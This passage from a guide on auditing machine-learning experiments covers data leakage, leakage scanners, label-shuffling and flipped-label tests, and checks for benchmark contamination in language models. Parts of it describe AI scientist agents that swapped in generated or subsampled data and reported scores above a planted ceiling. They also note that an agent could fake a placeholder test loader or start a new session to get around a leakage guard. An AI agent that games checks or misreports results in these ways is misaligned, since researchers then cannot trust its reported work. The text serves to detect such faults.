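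Random splits inflate the score on some datasets but not others. Roth compared random cross-validation with walk-forward evaluation, using training sets of the same size, on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps. Random cross-validation scored 2.3 points higher on average, but higher on only 57% of the datasets. The gap was largest where patterns change over time. On credit card fraud records, it was 12 points in a sample of 20,000 rows but only 1.3 points in the full 284,000. On 92 datasets of currency prices, where past prices are little help in predicting future ones, random splits did not inflate the score.

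### Dependence between training and test items

Two different rows can still be dependent. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that claimed to predict gene mutations from tissue images of new patients, although its training and test sets both contained images of the same patients.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 scans, five from each of 200 patients, and has to train a model to predict whether a patient carries a certain mutation. It puts a random 20% of the scans in the test set. The patient in a given test scan is absent from the training set only if their other four scans are also in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. So about 99.8% of the test scans come from patients the model has already trained on.

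In general, with *m* scans per patient and a share *t* of the scans in the test set, the probability that a test scan's patient is also in training is roughly

P = 1 − *t*^(*m* − 1)

| Scans per patient | Split by scan | Split by patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 0% |
| 3 | 96% | 0% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 0% |

Even two scans per patient are enough to cause a serious problem.

The effect on the score depends on how well the model can recognise people. Suppose it is right on 60% of scans from new patients, but for half of the scans from patients in the training set, it recognises a personal feature, such as the shape of the skull, and repeats that patient's label. Its measured accuracy will be 0.499 + 0.501 × 0.6, or about 80%. If the agent splits by patient instead, the test set will contain 200 scans from 40 patients who are not in the training set, and the measured accuracy will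 average 60%. That estimate is less certain than the number of scans suggests, since they come from only 40 people.

In scikit-learn, `GroupKFold` and `GroupShuffleSplit` keep all of a patient's rows on the same side of the split if the agent passes them the patient identifiers. The auditor needs the same identifiers to check whether any patient is in both the training and test sets. Roth points out that most public benchmark datasets lose their ID columns when somebody uploads them, so the auditor may have to go back to the original source.

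Whether a split by scan is wrong depends on the claim. If the hospital wants to use the model on future scans of the same 200 patients, the training set can legitimately include their earlier scans, and a split by date would be the right test.

It can also be hard to know which groups matter, such as families of proteins or people. When Rosenblatt and colleagues put relatives on opposite sides of the split, the correlations changed by at most 0.02 in their full datasets, but most of the participants had no relatives in the data. In a sample of 563 pairs of twins, the same mistake added 0.02 to 0.04. Repeating 20% of the participants added 0.28 for attention problems and 0.14 for the reasoning test. Having the same person on both sides of the split therefore seems much worse than having relatives on both sides, at least for brain scans.

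### The civil war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan's reanalysis of civil war prediction shows how far back an auditor may have to go. They started with 124 papers from 2016 to 2021. Fifteen predicted civil war and tested their models on separate data, and 12 of the 15 had complete code and data available. Four claimed that complex models beat logistic regression: Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019), and Kaufman and colleagues (2019). All four appeared in leading political science journals.

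The 2022 Princeton University paper gives the scores before and after correction. They are AUCs, except for Kaufman and colleagues, who reported accuracy.

| Paper | What leaked | Best complex model | Best logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski | Outcomes, through joint imputation | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | The same, through a reused file | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
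| Wang | The same, through a reused file | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman | Outcomes, through the features | 0.990 → 0.974 | 0.987 → 0.972 |

Muchlinski and colleagues had a separate test set, but more than 95% of its values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. They filled the gaps by running a function called `rfImpute` on the training and test data together, with the outcome (war or peace) among the variables it could use. The function used the relationships between outcome and features in the training data to generate features that matched each test row's true outcome. A test case whose true outcome was peace therefore received values typical of peace, and the random forest used those values to predict peace.

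The filled-in data helped the random forest more than the logistic regression because its agricultural export values for peaceful cases clustered in a narrow range. A random forest can learn that values in this range mean peace, whereas a logistic regression can only learn that peace becomes steadily more or less likely as exports rise.

Kapoor and Narayanan checked this explanation with a simulation that had a single feature and two overlapping classes. Because of the overlap, no classifier could be right more than about 69% of the time on new data. They deleted some of the feature's values and filled them in with the same method. The more values they deleted, the higher the measured accuracy, even though the data contained less real information.

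Muchlinski et al. had already released revised code in response to two published critiques of their paper. Both the original and revised code contained the imputation error, and neither critique mentioned it.

Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, then reused the training data that the Muchlinski team had released after filling in missing values, which made up about 17% of the original. The leak would remain however they split this file, because the features already contained information about the outcomes. An auditor who treated the downloaded file as raw data would have missed the leak. Comparing the file with the original dataset would have given a warning, since 777 rows with no recorded outcome in the original had the outcome "peace" in the filled-in version.

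Wang's comparison also used random folds, so the training data included years later than some of those being predicted. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the imputation and used data from before 1988 to predict later years, the best logistic regression scored 0.80 and the best complex model 0.77.

The fourth paper had a different type of leak. Kaufman and colleagues used a dataset with 17 columns that gave away the outcome to some degree. Thirteen recorded wars directly, such as the number of civil wars in progress, or had values only where a war had begun, such as its estimated duration. The other four described population, income and the political system, all things a war can change within the year. Kapoor and Narayanan removed the thirteen and used earlier values of the four. For comparison, they also added a simple rule that predicts the same outcome for each country as the year before.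 The rule was right 97.5% of the time, and no corrected model beat it.

The corrections remove the evidence for complex models, but they don't prove that logistic regression is better. The Muchlinski test set contained only 19 outbreaks of war, too few for the difference between 0.64 and 0.68 to be strong evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan also had to switch to another imputation method for that paper, because `rfImpute` can't fill a completely empty column, and they don't recommend testing anything on data with 95% of the values missing.

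These details help explain why they say that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. Muchlinski and colleagues did not report how much of the test data was missing. In the two papers that reused their file, the error came from preprocessing that someone else had done.

### How much each type inflates the score

Many textbooks and courses warn students never to scale the data before splitting it. Roth argues that this emphasis is misplaced, because joint scaling is among the least harmful kinds of leakage. Roth, using 2,047 datasets, and Sharma, using eight, each ran a correct and a faulty version of the same analysis on the same data. The table gives the average change in AUC, in points.

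| Fault | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Joint scaling | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| Joint median imputation | −0.1 | not tested separately |
| Target encoding before the split | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Joint feature selection | +1.9 | +0.1 with few features, +1.8 with many |
| Duplicates | +1.5 (20% of test rows) | +1.3 to +2.6 (10%, flexible models) |
| Random split of dated rows | not tested | +2.3 |
| Split that ignores groups | not tested | +1.0 (one dataset) |

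The two agree closely on scaling, probably because scaling doesn't use the labels and an average over 1,900 rows, about the size of Roth's typical dataset, hardly changes when the test rows are added or removed. Even with 50 rows, Roth measured an inflation of just half a point. Rosenblatt and colleagues also found almost no effect when they corrected for differences between scanning sites using all the data at once. When they removed the influence of background variables the same way, the correlations fell, by 0.02 to 0.09 in one dataset.

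In theory, such steps can be unsafe. As Sharma acknowledges, Moscovich and Rosset have shown that preprocessing without labels can bias a validation score in either direction. Their examples include rescaling, grouping rare categories, and keeping only the columns with the highest variance. The last was harmless in the random-label example but isn't in general. Sharma and Roth also measured the effect of scaling mostly on rows in random order. If values drift over time, an average that includes future rows could reveal more.

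Steps with the same name can do very different amounts of damage. Sharma's joint imputation used column medians to fill in the 20% of values that were missing, and it had almost no effect. The Muchlinski paper's joint imputation used the outcomes to fill in the 95% of values that were missing, and correcting it lowered the AUC by 0.30. An auditor with limited time should therefore look first at steps that used test labels or copied test rows. Joint scaling is still an error and usually takes a few minutes to correct, but it is rarely a good reason to reject a result unless the claimed improvement is tiny.

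These averages shouldn't be used as corrections, for example by subtracting two points from a score because the agent selected features too early. Each study is a single-author preprint, and Sharma added artificial features to produce two of the leaks. More importantly, the effects vary enormously between datasets. Target encoding added 9.8 points on an extramarital affairs survey and almost nothing on a wine dataset, where the correct score was already close to 1. In Roth's data, the effect of joint feature selection reached 10 points when there were about as many features as rows, and the random-label example had a hundred features per row.

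When Roth put four leaks into one analysis, the total inflation was smaller than the sum of their separate effects in 92% of the datasets. If an auditor finds three leaks and corrects only one, the score may barely move, because the other two are still enough to keep it high. The agent has to correct all three and rerun the analysis.

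## Code scanners and tests with a known answer

Tracing a pipeline by hand is slow, so an auditor with many experiments to check needs to automate part of the work. Static checks, such as leakage scanners, analyze the code without running it. Dynamic checks run the code, and the most useful ones alter the data first so that the auditor knows what score a sound pipeline should get.

### How a scanner follows the data

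Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, built a scanner for Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that mix Python code with its results. It automates much of the tracing an auditor would do by hand:

1. It finds the calls that fit or score a model, such as `fit` and `predict`, and notes which data each one receives.
2. It follows those data back through the code to where they were loaded.
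3. It marks any step on the way that combines or copies rows as suspicious, and treats the rest as harmless.
4. It compares the history of the training data with that of the test data.

The scanner can then give any of three warnings. Preprocessing leakage means a step that combines rows used test rows, and its result reached the training data. Overlap leakage means the model trained on test rows or copies of them. Multi-test leakage means the notebook scored models on the same data more than once and has no other data for a final test.

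In the faulty fragment from the previous section, the imputer's `fit_transform` call receives all of `X`, and both `X_train` and `X_test` come from the result. The scanner can issue a warning from this pattern without the data or any information about what the columns mean.

The scanner needs to know which functions combine rows. The researchers labelled these by hand for five common Python libraries, so the scanner can miss a leak in a function from another library or in a custom function that the agent imports from a separate file. It also has to guess whether two datasets share rows. If the code puts rows 1 to 100 in one set and rows 51 onward in the other, the scanner treats the split as correct. An auditor with the split files would immediately find the 50 shared rows.

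### What scanners catch and miss

One of the researchers labelled 100 notebooks by hand to measure the scanner's accuracy, and consulted a second expert wherever the labels and the scanner disagreed. Forty notebooks contained at least one type of leakage. The scanner could process 94 of the 100. In those 94, 40 of its 41 warnings were correct (97.6% precision), and it found 40 of the 59 leaks (67.8% recall).

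Yang and colleagues also report an accuracy of 92.9%, which is less informative. The figure covers three possible leaks per notebook, and most of these were absent, so a scanner that never gave a warning would have scored 79%.

A warning from this scanner is therefore strong evidence of a leak, but the lack of a warning is weak evidence that there is none. Unsupported libraries caused six of the 19 misses. Another three occurred because the code saved a model to a file and loaded it again, which the scanner could not trace through. This is a bigger problem with AI agents, which often split their work into several scripts that pass files to each other.

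People miss leaks too. The hand labels were initially wrong for seven of the 100 notebooks. In notebooks with preprocessing leakage, the leaking step was on average 293 lines from where the model used the data. The scanner took about three seconds per notebook.

The researchers then ran the scanner on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub, and it flagged 29.6% of them. The rate was 33% for student assignments and 16% for tutorials. The true rates were probably higher, because the scanner misses some leakage. Only 5.5% of the notebooks used pipeline objects like the one in the corrected fragment, and the scanner found preprocessing leakage in 18% of those, often because the author had left some preprocessing outside the object.

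Scanners of this kind can't find a leak that depends on what the data mean. They can't distinguish the billing code in the readmission example from any other column, or a random split by hospital stay from any other random split. They would also have missed the leak in the two civil-war papers that reused another team's filled-in file, because the faulty step wasn't in those papers' code.

Scanners can correctly flag leakage that has little effect on the results. One of the most common sources of preprocessing leakage in the notebooks was scaling the training and test data together, which usually has almost no effect on the score. When Yang and colleagues corrected some of the notebooks, the scores often barely changed.

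### Newer scanners

Several later tools use the same approach, including *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which puts Yang and colleagues' scanner into a popular code editor but doesn't measure its accuracy again. It also offers automatic fixes, which should be checked. For multi-test leakage, it inserts a call to a placeholder function, `load_test_data()`, meant to load a new test set. An agent told to clear all warnings could write that function itself and have it return the old test rows.

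Running a notebook's cells out of order can also create a leak that isn't visible when reading the notebook from top to bottom. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) describes a tool that follows the actual order of execution.

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) replaces the hand-labelled functions with questions to a language model. The tool prompts a small model with 66 yes-or-no questions about each file, such as whether the code computes a scaling statistic on data that include test rows. A larger model generated the questions beforehand. The small model runs on a single graphics processor and takes 1 to 2.5 minutes per file.

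Samsonau tested it on the notebooks that Yang and colleagues had labelled by hand:

| Type of leakage | Notebooks with it, out of 100 | Notebooks Yang and colleagues' scanner flagged | scicode-lint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 20 | 15 | 100% recall, 65% precision |
| Overlap | 8 | 7 | Detected none |
| Multi-test | 32 | 19 | 18% recall, 80% precision |

The two tools have different strengths, so it makes sense to run both. scicode-lint found every case of preprocessing leakage, but it gave about one false warning for every two correct ones. It was much worse at finding the other two types, which require the scanner to connect distant parts of the code.

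On code from published papers, overall precision was 62% for the 38 papers that Samsonau used to refine the questions. It was 54% for a fresh set. In the most serious category, which includes data leakage, only 5 of 21 warnings in the first set were valid. A language model judged validity here, so these figures are less reliable than those from the notebooks. Refining the questions cut false warnings from 408 to 45, but also cut valid ones from 116 to 85.

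scicode-lint reads one file at a time, and only 13% of the relevant files in the first set of papers contained a complete pipeline. Samsonau left the rest out of the test. The small model has eight billion parameters, and a larger one might well do better, but Samsonau didn't compare models.

Another approach is to make the leaky call fail. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) describes a library for Python and R whose `fit` function raises an error if the data didn't come from the library's own `split` function. Its final scoring function works only once per test set. This could suit AI agents, since a research group can require them to use the library. However, the guarantee covers only one session and one split, so an agent can get around it by starting a new session and splitting the data again. The library also doesn't catch a column that contains the label under another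 name. Roth hasn't yet tested whether the library reduces leakage in practice.

Programs can also check whether an experiment's files agree. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used such a program to trace each number in a report to its source. The program flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with the results file or the run log, but none of 25 fabricated results that were the same in all three places. To find an error that every file repeats, an auditor needs outside knowledge of what the result should be.

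### Shuffling the labels

One test with a known answer is to shuffle the labels randomly. Nothing can then predict them, so a sound pipeline should score no better than chance. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends rerunning the whole analysis on the shuffled labels, including preprocessing and feature selection. If the score stays clearly above chance, something in the pipeline is probably passing test labels to the model.

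The shuffle has to come before every step that uses the labels:

```python
y = rng.permutation(y)                       # shuffle first
X = SelectKBest(k=20).fit_transform(X, y)    # then rerun every step
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
```

Yang and colleagues give an example of a failed test. They generated 10,000 random features and random labels for 200 samples, chose the 25 best features before splitting the data, and got 76% accuracy. The test set had 50 rows, so the standard error at chance level is √(0.25/50), or about 7 points. A result 26 points above chance is therefore very unlikely to be luck. With smaller gaps, the auditor should repeat the shuffle several times and average the scores.

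An example in *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) shows why it matters when the labels are shuffled. The data had 40 people with three measurements each, and the predictors were mostly noise. A sound analysis gave an AUC of 0.54. Korkmaz then added a column with each person's average outcome, which includes the outcome the model has to predict, and the AUC rose to 0.92 with the same split. If an auditor shuffles the labels before the code computes that column, each label still makes up a third of its own average. With two equally common outcomes, the column alone then has an expected AUC of 13/16, or about 0.81, so the test exposes the leak. If the auditor shuffles the labels after the code has computed the column, the column is unrelated to the shuffled labels, the AUC falls to about 0.5, and the test misses the leak.

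Some published versions of the test are weaker for this reason. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide to reusing published models, shuffles only the training labels and refits the model. That can miss a leak in an earlier step, such as feature selection on the true labels. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security tool for language models, describes a quicker check that compares the existing predictions with shuffled labels and treats a score above chance as a sign of leakage. But the shuffled labels are unrelated to the predictions, so the score will be around chance even if the model trained on the entire test set. This check can find a bug in the scoring code, but not leakage. *Gate AI* also mentions a slower version that refits the whole pipeline, which is the better test for leakage.

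Chance level isn't always 50%. In the same evaluation, the F1 score on shuffled labels was 84.44%, which is what a program would get by calling every case positive. The F1 of such a program is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of positive cases. The auditor should always work out the chance level for the measure in use.

When patients have several scans each, the auditor should shuffle labels by patient, so that all of a patient's scans share one random label. If the auditor shuffles scan by scan, one patient's scans get unrelated labels, so recognising the patient doesn't help the model and the pipeline passes despite the leak. In the earlier example with 200 patients and five scans each, the model recognised the patient in about half of the test scans. With labels shuffled by patient, it would get those right and guess the others, for an accuracy of about 75%.

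Label shuffling can't detect an illegitimate feature that was already in the raw data. The hospital's billing code matches the true readmissions but not the shuffled ones, so the score drops to chance and the pipeline passes. The test also misses leakage if an agent chose features after looking at all the data and then typed them into its script as a fixed list. To catch that, the auditor has to give the agent shuffled data at the start and have it redo the whole project, which takes far more work than rerunning a script.

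### Adding noise and removing suspects

An auditor can also keep the true labels and add columns of random numbers. These contain no information about new cases, so they should not raise the test score.

Sharma used this idea to measure the leaks described in the previous section, adding at least 150 random columns to each dataset before the code chose the best 25. Choosing the columns before the split raised the score on seven of eight datasets. Sharma also added a random category, and encoding it before the split raised the score on all eight.

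One random column is usually too few to test a selection step. In the random-label example, the recipe kept 100 of 5,000 predictors, so an added random column would have had about a 2% chance of being kept. An auditor who tests only a random forest might also overlook the leak. In Sharma's tests, early feature selection added about 2.5 points to the AUC for logistic regression and nearest-neighbour models, but only 0.7 for random forests.

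Most models fit a little noise in their training data, so a model may give some weight to a random column even when nothing is wrong. The auditor can check whether the column helps on the test rows by shuffling its values among those rows and scoring the model again. If the score falls by more than it normally varies, the column was helping, and leakage is the likely reason.

To test a suspicious column that is already in the data, the auditor can remove it and rerun the pipeline. A large fall in the score shows that the model depended on the column, but the column may still be legitimate, since removing the results of a good blood test would cause the same fall. If the score doesn't change, other columns may contain the same information. Removing just one of the 13 columns that revealed the outcome in the civil-war dataset would probably have made little difference, so it is safer to remove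 related columns together.

The reverse test is often more informative. The auditor trains a model on only the suspicious columns, which should be useless for prediction. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a contest to identify marine animals from sound recordings. One team got almost 100% accuracy using only the length, time stamp and order of the files. Any model trained on that dataset could have learned the same shortcut.

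### Flipping a known share of the test labels

The tests so far check whether a score is at chance, or stays the same, when it should. An auditor can also set a ceiling that no sound model should exceed. Suppose the labels are binary and the auditor secretly flips a randomly chosen share *q* of the test labels. A model that has not seen the flipped labels can't predict which ones they are.

Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the original labels. It now gets credit in two situations. Either it is right and the label is unchanged, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *q*), or it is wrong and the label has been flipped to match, with probability (1 − *a*)*q*. Its expected measured accuracy is the sum:

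*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q* = *q* + *a*(1 − 2*q*)

If *q* is below one half, this reaches its maximum of 1 − *q* when the model is perfect (*a* = 1). With 20% of the labels flipped, even a perfect model should score only 80%. The bound also holds if the original labels contain mistakes, because *a* measures agreement with those labels and can't be more than 1.

If each of the *n* test labels has an independent probability *q* of being flipped, a perfect model's score has a standard error of

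√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

For *q* = 0.2 and *n* = 10,000, the standard error is 0.4 points, so a score above about 81.2%, three standard errors over the 80% ceiling, would be very hard to explain by luck. With only 500 test rows, the standard error is 1.8 points, and a score of 83% would be unremarkable.

The idea of planting noise to catch bad practice comes from economics. In *Screening p-Hackers*, Echenique and He (2021) proposed that statistical agencies add noise to data before publishing them. Researchers who try many explanations until one fits will often pick one that fits only because of the noise, while those who start with a well-founded hypothesis are barely affected.

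### Two AI scientist systems under a ceiling

Luo and colleagues adapted this idea to test whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 would use test labels to improve their results. They invented a task in which a model has to accept or reject sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. Because the task was new, the systems' language models couldn't have seen the answers in pretraining. The dataset had 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test sequences.

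The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in all three sets or only in the validation and test sets, and did not tell the systems. Each system had 20 runs, five in each of the four conditions. The researchers presented the ceilings, 80% and 70%, to the systems as the best previous results.

Most scores were at or below the ceiling, but four of The AI Scientist v2's runs were far above it, at 97.48% to 100%. On the full test set, a score of 100% would be 50 standard errors above an 80% ceiling.

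When Luo and colleagues inspected these four runs, they found that all four were among the seven, mentioned earlier, in which one of the systems had used a subsample or data it had generated. They concluded that neither system had peeked at the test data, though the obvious explanation would be that the system had trained on the test set and memorised the flipped labels.

| Run with substituted data | Ceiling | Reported test accuracy |
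|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, run 11 | 70% | 66.00% |
| Agent Laboratory, run 16 | 70% | 71.00% |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 3 | 80% | 80.30% |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 7 | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 8 | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 11 | 70% | 97.48% |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 13 | 70% | 100% |

The four highest scores probably came from generated data. Labels that the system made up would contain no planted errors. A random subsample would contain about the same share of flipped labels as the full set, so it would have a similar ceiling.

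An auditor who looked only at the scores could easily have misdiagnosed the fault in The AI Scientist v2's experiment. The ceiling scores were a sign that something was wrong with those four runs, but identifying the fault required reading the code. Removing a leak would not have helped, because the system had to rerun the experiment on the data it was given.

The ceiling also didn't help with the other three runs in the table. Agent Laboratory's run 11 scored below 70% even with data it had generated, which it used to make training or prototyping faster, according to its log. The other two scores, 71.00% and 80.30%, were too close to their ceilings to prove anything. An auditor can catch such substitutions more directly by checking file hashes and counting the rows the code scored.

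A score below the ceiling doesn't rule out leakage either, because a weak model has room to cheat. Suppose a model memorises a share *s* of the test labels, flipped ones included, and treats the remaining rows normally. With 20% of the labels flipped, it has to memorise this much before its expected score passes 80%:

| Accuracy on original labels without leakage | Expected score with 20% flipped, no leakage | Share memorised before the score passes 80% |
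|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 68% | 38% |
| 95% | 77% | 13% |

One of Agent Laboratory's runs scored 70.57%, below the 80% ceiling. That score could have come from a fairly good model with no leakage, or from one that had memorised 41% of the test labels and guessed the rest. Luo and colleagues' conclusion is still reasonable for most of the runs. Several of Agent Laboratory's scores were close to 50%, so those models could have memorised only a small share of the test labels. The 15 runs in which The AI Scientist v2 used the proper data all scored within three points of the ceiling and never above it, which would be unlikely if it had been training on test labels.

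An auditor who has the model's prediction for each row can settle the unclear cases by scoring the flipped and unflipped rows separately. A sound model agrees with a share *a* of the unflipped labels and 1 − *a* of the flipped ones, so the two shares add up to 1 whatever the model's accuracy. If the model has memorised a share *s* of the labels, the two shares add up to 1 + *s*. For the run at 70.57%, a total near 1 would mean no leakage, and a total near 1.41 would mean that the model had memorised 41% of the test labels. With 2,000 flipped and 8,000 unflipped rows, the standard error of the total is at most about 1.3 percentage points, so this test could detect memorisation of as little as 4% or 5% of the test set.

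## Checking whether the model or agent had already seen the answers

An experiment can pass every check so far and still have a contaminated score. Even if the training and test files share no rows, the language model behind the agent may have been pretrained on web pages containing the test answers, or the agent may have downloaded them during the run. Comparing the files won't detect either problem. Shuffling the labels won't either, because a model that has memorized the true answers will score at chance on shuffled ones, just as an uncontaminated model would.

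An auditor has to investigate these two routes differently. Pretraining was usually done by another company that doesn't publish its data, so the auditor mostly has to use the model's behavior to infer what it read. A download happened during the experiment, so the trace should record it.

### Looking for test items in the training data

If the auditor has the pretraining data, the obvious test is to search them for the benchmark. The usual method compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used runs of up to 13 words to check GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The procedure is roughly this:

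1. Convert the test items and the training text to lower case and remove the punctuation.
2. List every 13-word run in each item. A 60-word question has 48 of them.
3. Flag the item if any of its runs occurs in the training data.
4. Score the model separately on flagged and unflagged items.

A much higher score on the flagged items suggests that memory is helping, although those items may also just be easier.

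The test assumes that copies are nearly word for word and that a match includes the answer, but both assumptions are often wrong. In three reading-comprehension benchmarks, Brown and colleagues flagged more than 90% of the items, but in every overlap they inspected, the training data contained only the passage, not the questions and answers. The test can also miss copied questions. Changing every 13th word of a 60-word question, four words in all, breaks all 48 of its 13-word runs. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Shuo Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. Its scores rivalled those of GPT-4, and n-gram checks missed the rewording.

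### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random string that a benchmark's creators put in all of its files. Developers can use it to filter those files out of their training data, and an auditor can use it to check whether they did. In the simplest check, the auditor gives the model the first half of the string and asks for the rest. The model would be extremely unlikely to guess 16 random characters, so a correct completion is very strong evidence that it trained on text containing the string.

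Some models have read the string but can't recite it. A more sensitive version, based on a ranking method from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini and colleagues, 2019), requires some preparation:

1. Before releasing the benchmark, generate 1,000 random strings of the same form.
2. Pick one at random to publish in the files, and keep the other 999 private.
3. Later, compute the probability that the model gives to each of the 1,000 strings, and rank them.

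If the model never saw the published string, the string is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being in the top *r* is *r*/1,000, or 0.1% for first place.

Even if the canary string ranks first, that doesn't prove that the model saw the test answers, because the string could have come from a web page about the benchmark. A negative result is also only weak evidence that the model didn't see them. People who copy a question into a forum post usually omit the canary, so a developer can remove every file containing the string and still train on the questions.

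### Min-K% Prob

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) proposed a membership test, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The test needs neither the training data nor any preparation. An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and a text from the training data should contain fewer.

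The auditor runs the text through the model and records the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. The score is the average log probability of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

Min-K% Prob(*x*) = (1/|*E*|) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens *x*ᵢ in *E*

Here *E* is the set of those least likely tokens and |*E*| is the number of them. Shi and colleagues used K = 20, so for a text of ten tokens, *E* contains two. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is about −4.3. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, it is about −1.4, which is stronger evidence that the model has seen the text. The auditor chooses a cut-off using texts that the model is known to have seen or not seen.

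Using a model's probabilities to detect memorized text requires access to the probabilities of text the auditor supplies, which many commercial services don't provide. This method also assumes that high probabilities come from memory, when they might come from plain wording or stock phrases.

### Why membership tests are often weak

Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of about 0.72 on a dataset they built from Wikipedia. The texts the models had seen were about events before 2017, and the unseen ones were about events from 2023 onward. The date is therefore a confound, because a method can separate the two groups by recognising recent events, without detecting whether a model had seen the text. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that on several such datasets, including this one, simple classifiers that did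 not use the language model did better than the published membership tests.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) removed most of the confound by using models with public training data and drawing the seen and unseen texts from the same sources. In most settings, Min-K% Prob and the other tests barely beat guessing. One likely reason is that large models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, which leaves little trace of any single passage.

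A test with an AUC of 0.6 is too weak to judge single items. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.6 means that the averages are only 0.36 standard deviations apart. A cut-off that flags 5% of unseen items will then flag about 10% of seen ones and miss the rest. If the model has seen half of the benchmark, a third of the flagged items will be false alarms.

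Averaging over a whole benchmark greatly reduces noise. With 500 benchmark items and 500 comparison texts, the standard error of the difference is only 0.06 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.36 would be obvious. But a slight difference in style or topic between the two sets could also produce a gap that size, and averaging would not remove it. The result is therefore reliable only if the comparison texts closely match the benchmark items in both.

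### Writing the benchmark again

One way to get good comparison items is to write new ones. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of roughly 1,200 similar problems that people wrote without help from language models. The new problems were matched to the old ones on the share of people who could solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. A model that had learned the skill should do equally well on both sets.

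Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization explains part of the difference.

This approach directly measures how much the score is inflated, which neither a canary nor Min-K% Prob can do. However, it assumes that the two sets are equally hard, and it needs many items. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two sets of this size is about 1.6 points, so a drop of less than 3 points could easily be chance. The new problems also have to stay private, or later models may train on them. GSM1k is mainly of historical interest because grade-school problems are too easy for current models.

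### Matched controls on SWE-bench Verified

Writing new items is harder when each one is a real bug in a large program. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such bugs. For each, a model receives a user's bug report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and has to fix the program so that it passes hidden tests. The reports and the original fixes are public.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2026) reported that models were much better at naming the file that needed fixing for bugs in SWE-bench Verified than for bugs from elsewhere. The models could not see the code, so they may have remembered the answers. The gap could also reflect differences between the two sets of bugs, because the other bugs came from different projects and the benchmark's creators deliberately chose clear bug reports.

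In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with matched controls, which are comparable items from outside the benchmark. They paired each benchmark bug with another from the same project. The two fixes had to be no more than a year apart and differ by at most one changed file, and the two bug reports had to be within 200 words of each other in length. This produced 199 pairs.

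They then looked for reports that gave away the answer. The name of a file to fix appeared in 63 of the 199 benchmark reports and 57 of the control reports. Removing every pair in which either report did this left 101, and they dropped one more because both halves concerned the same bug. For the remaining 100 pairs, each model had three guesses per bug:

| Model | Correct on benchmark | Correct on controls | Gap in points (95% interval) | Gap with each project weighted equally |
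|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | +10 (−3 to +23) | +10.9 (−11.6 to +33.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | +7 (−7 to +21) | +8.1 (−7.9 to +24.0) |

Both models did better on the benchmark, but every interval includes zero. Yang, Qin and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive, since 100 pairs is a small sample. The width of GPT-4.1's interval implies that an auditor would need about 345 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. The screening removed half of the pairs, so the auditor would have to start with nearly 700, but the whole benchmark has only 500 bugs.

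Even a clear gap could have had other explanations. The benchmark's reports may be clearer in ways that matching on length doesn't capture. But the controls were public too, so both models may have read them in pretraining, which would shrink the gap. The screening also left mostly short reports, averaging 172 words on the benchmark side, compared with 328 in the pairs it removed.

A second experiment asked the models to reproduce the original fix and used a program to look for exact lines from it. The program found a match in only 3 of 168 responses. Two of the researchers then read a sample of responses and judged that five showed specific knowledge of the fix. The program had flagged only one of those five, and its other two matches were false alarms. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often models reproduce fixes. An auditor who uses an automatic scorer to look for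 memorised answers should check it against human judgement before interpreting a low count.

### OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark

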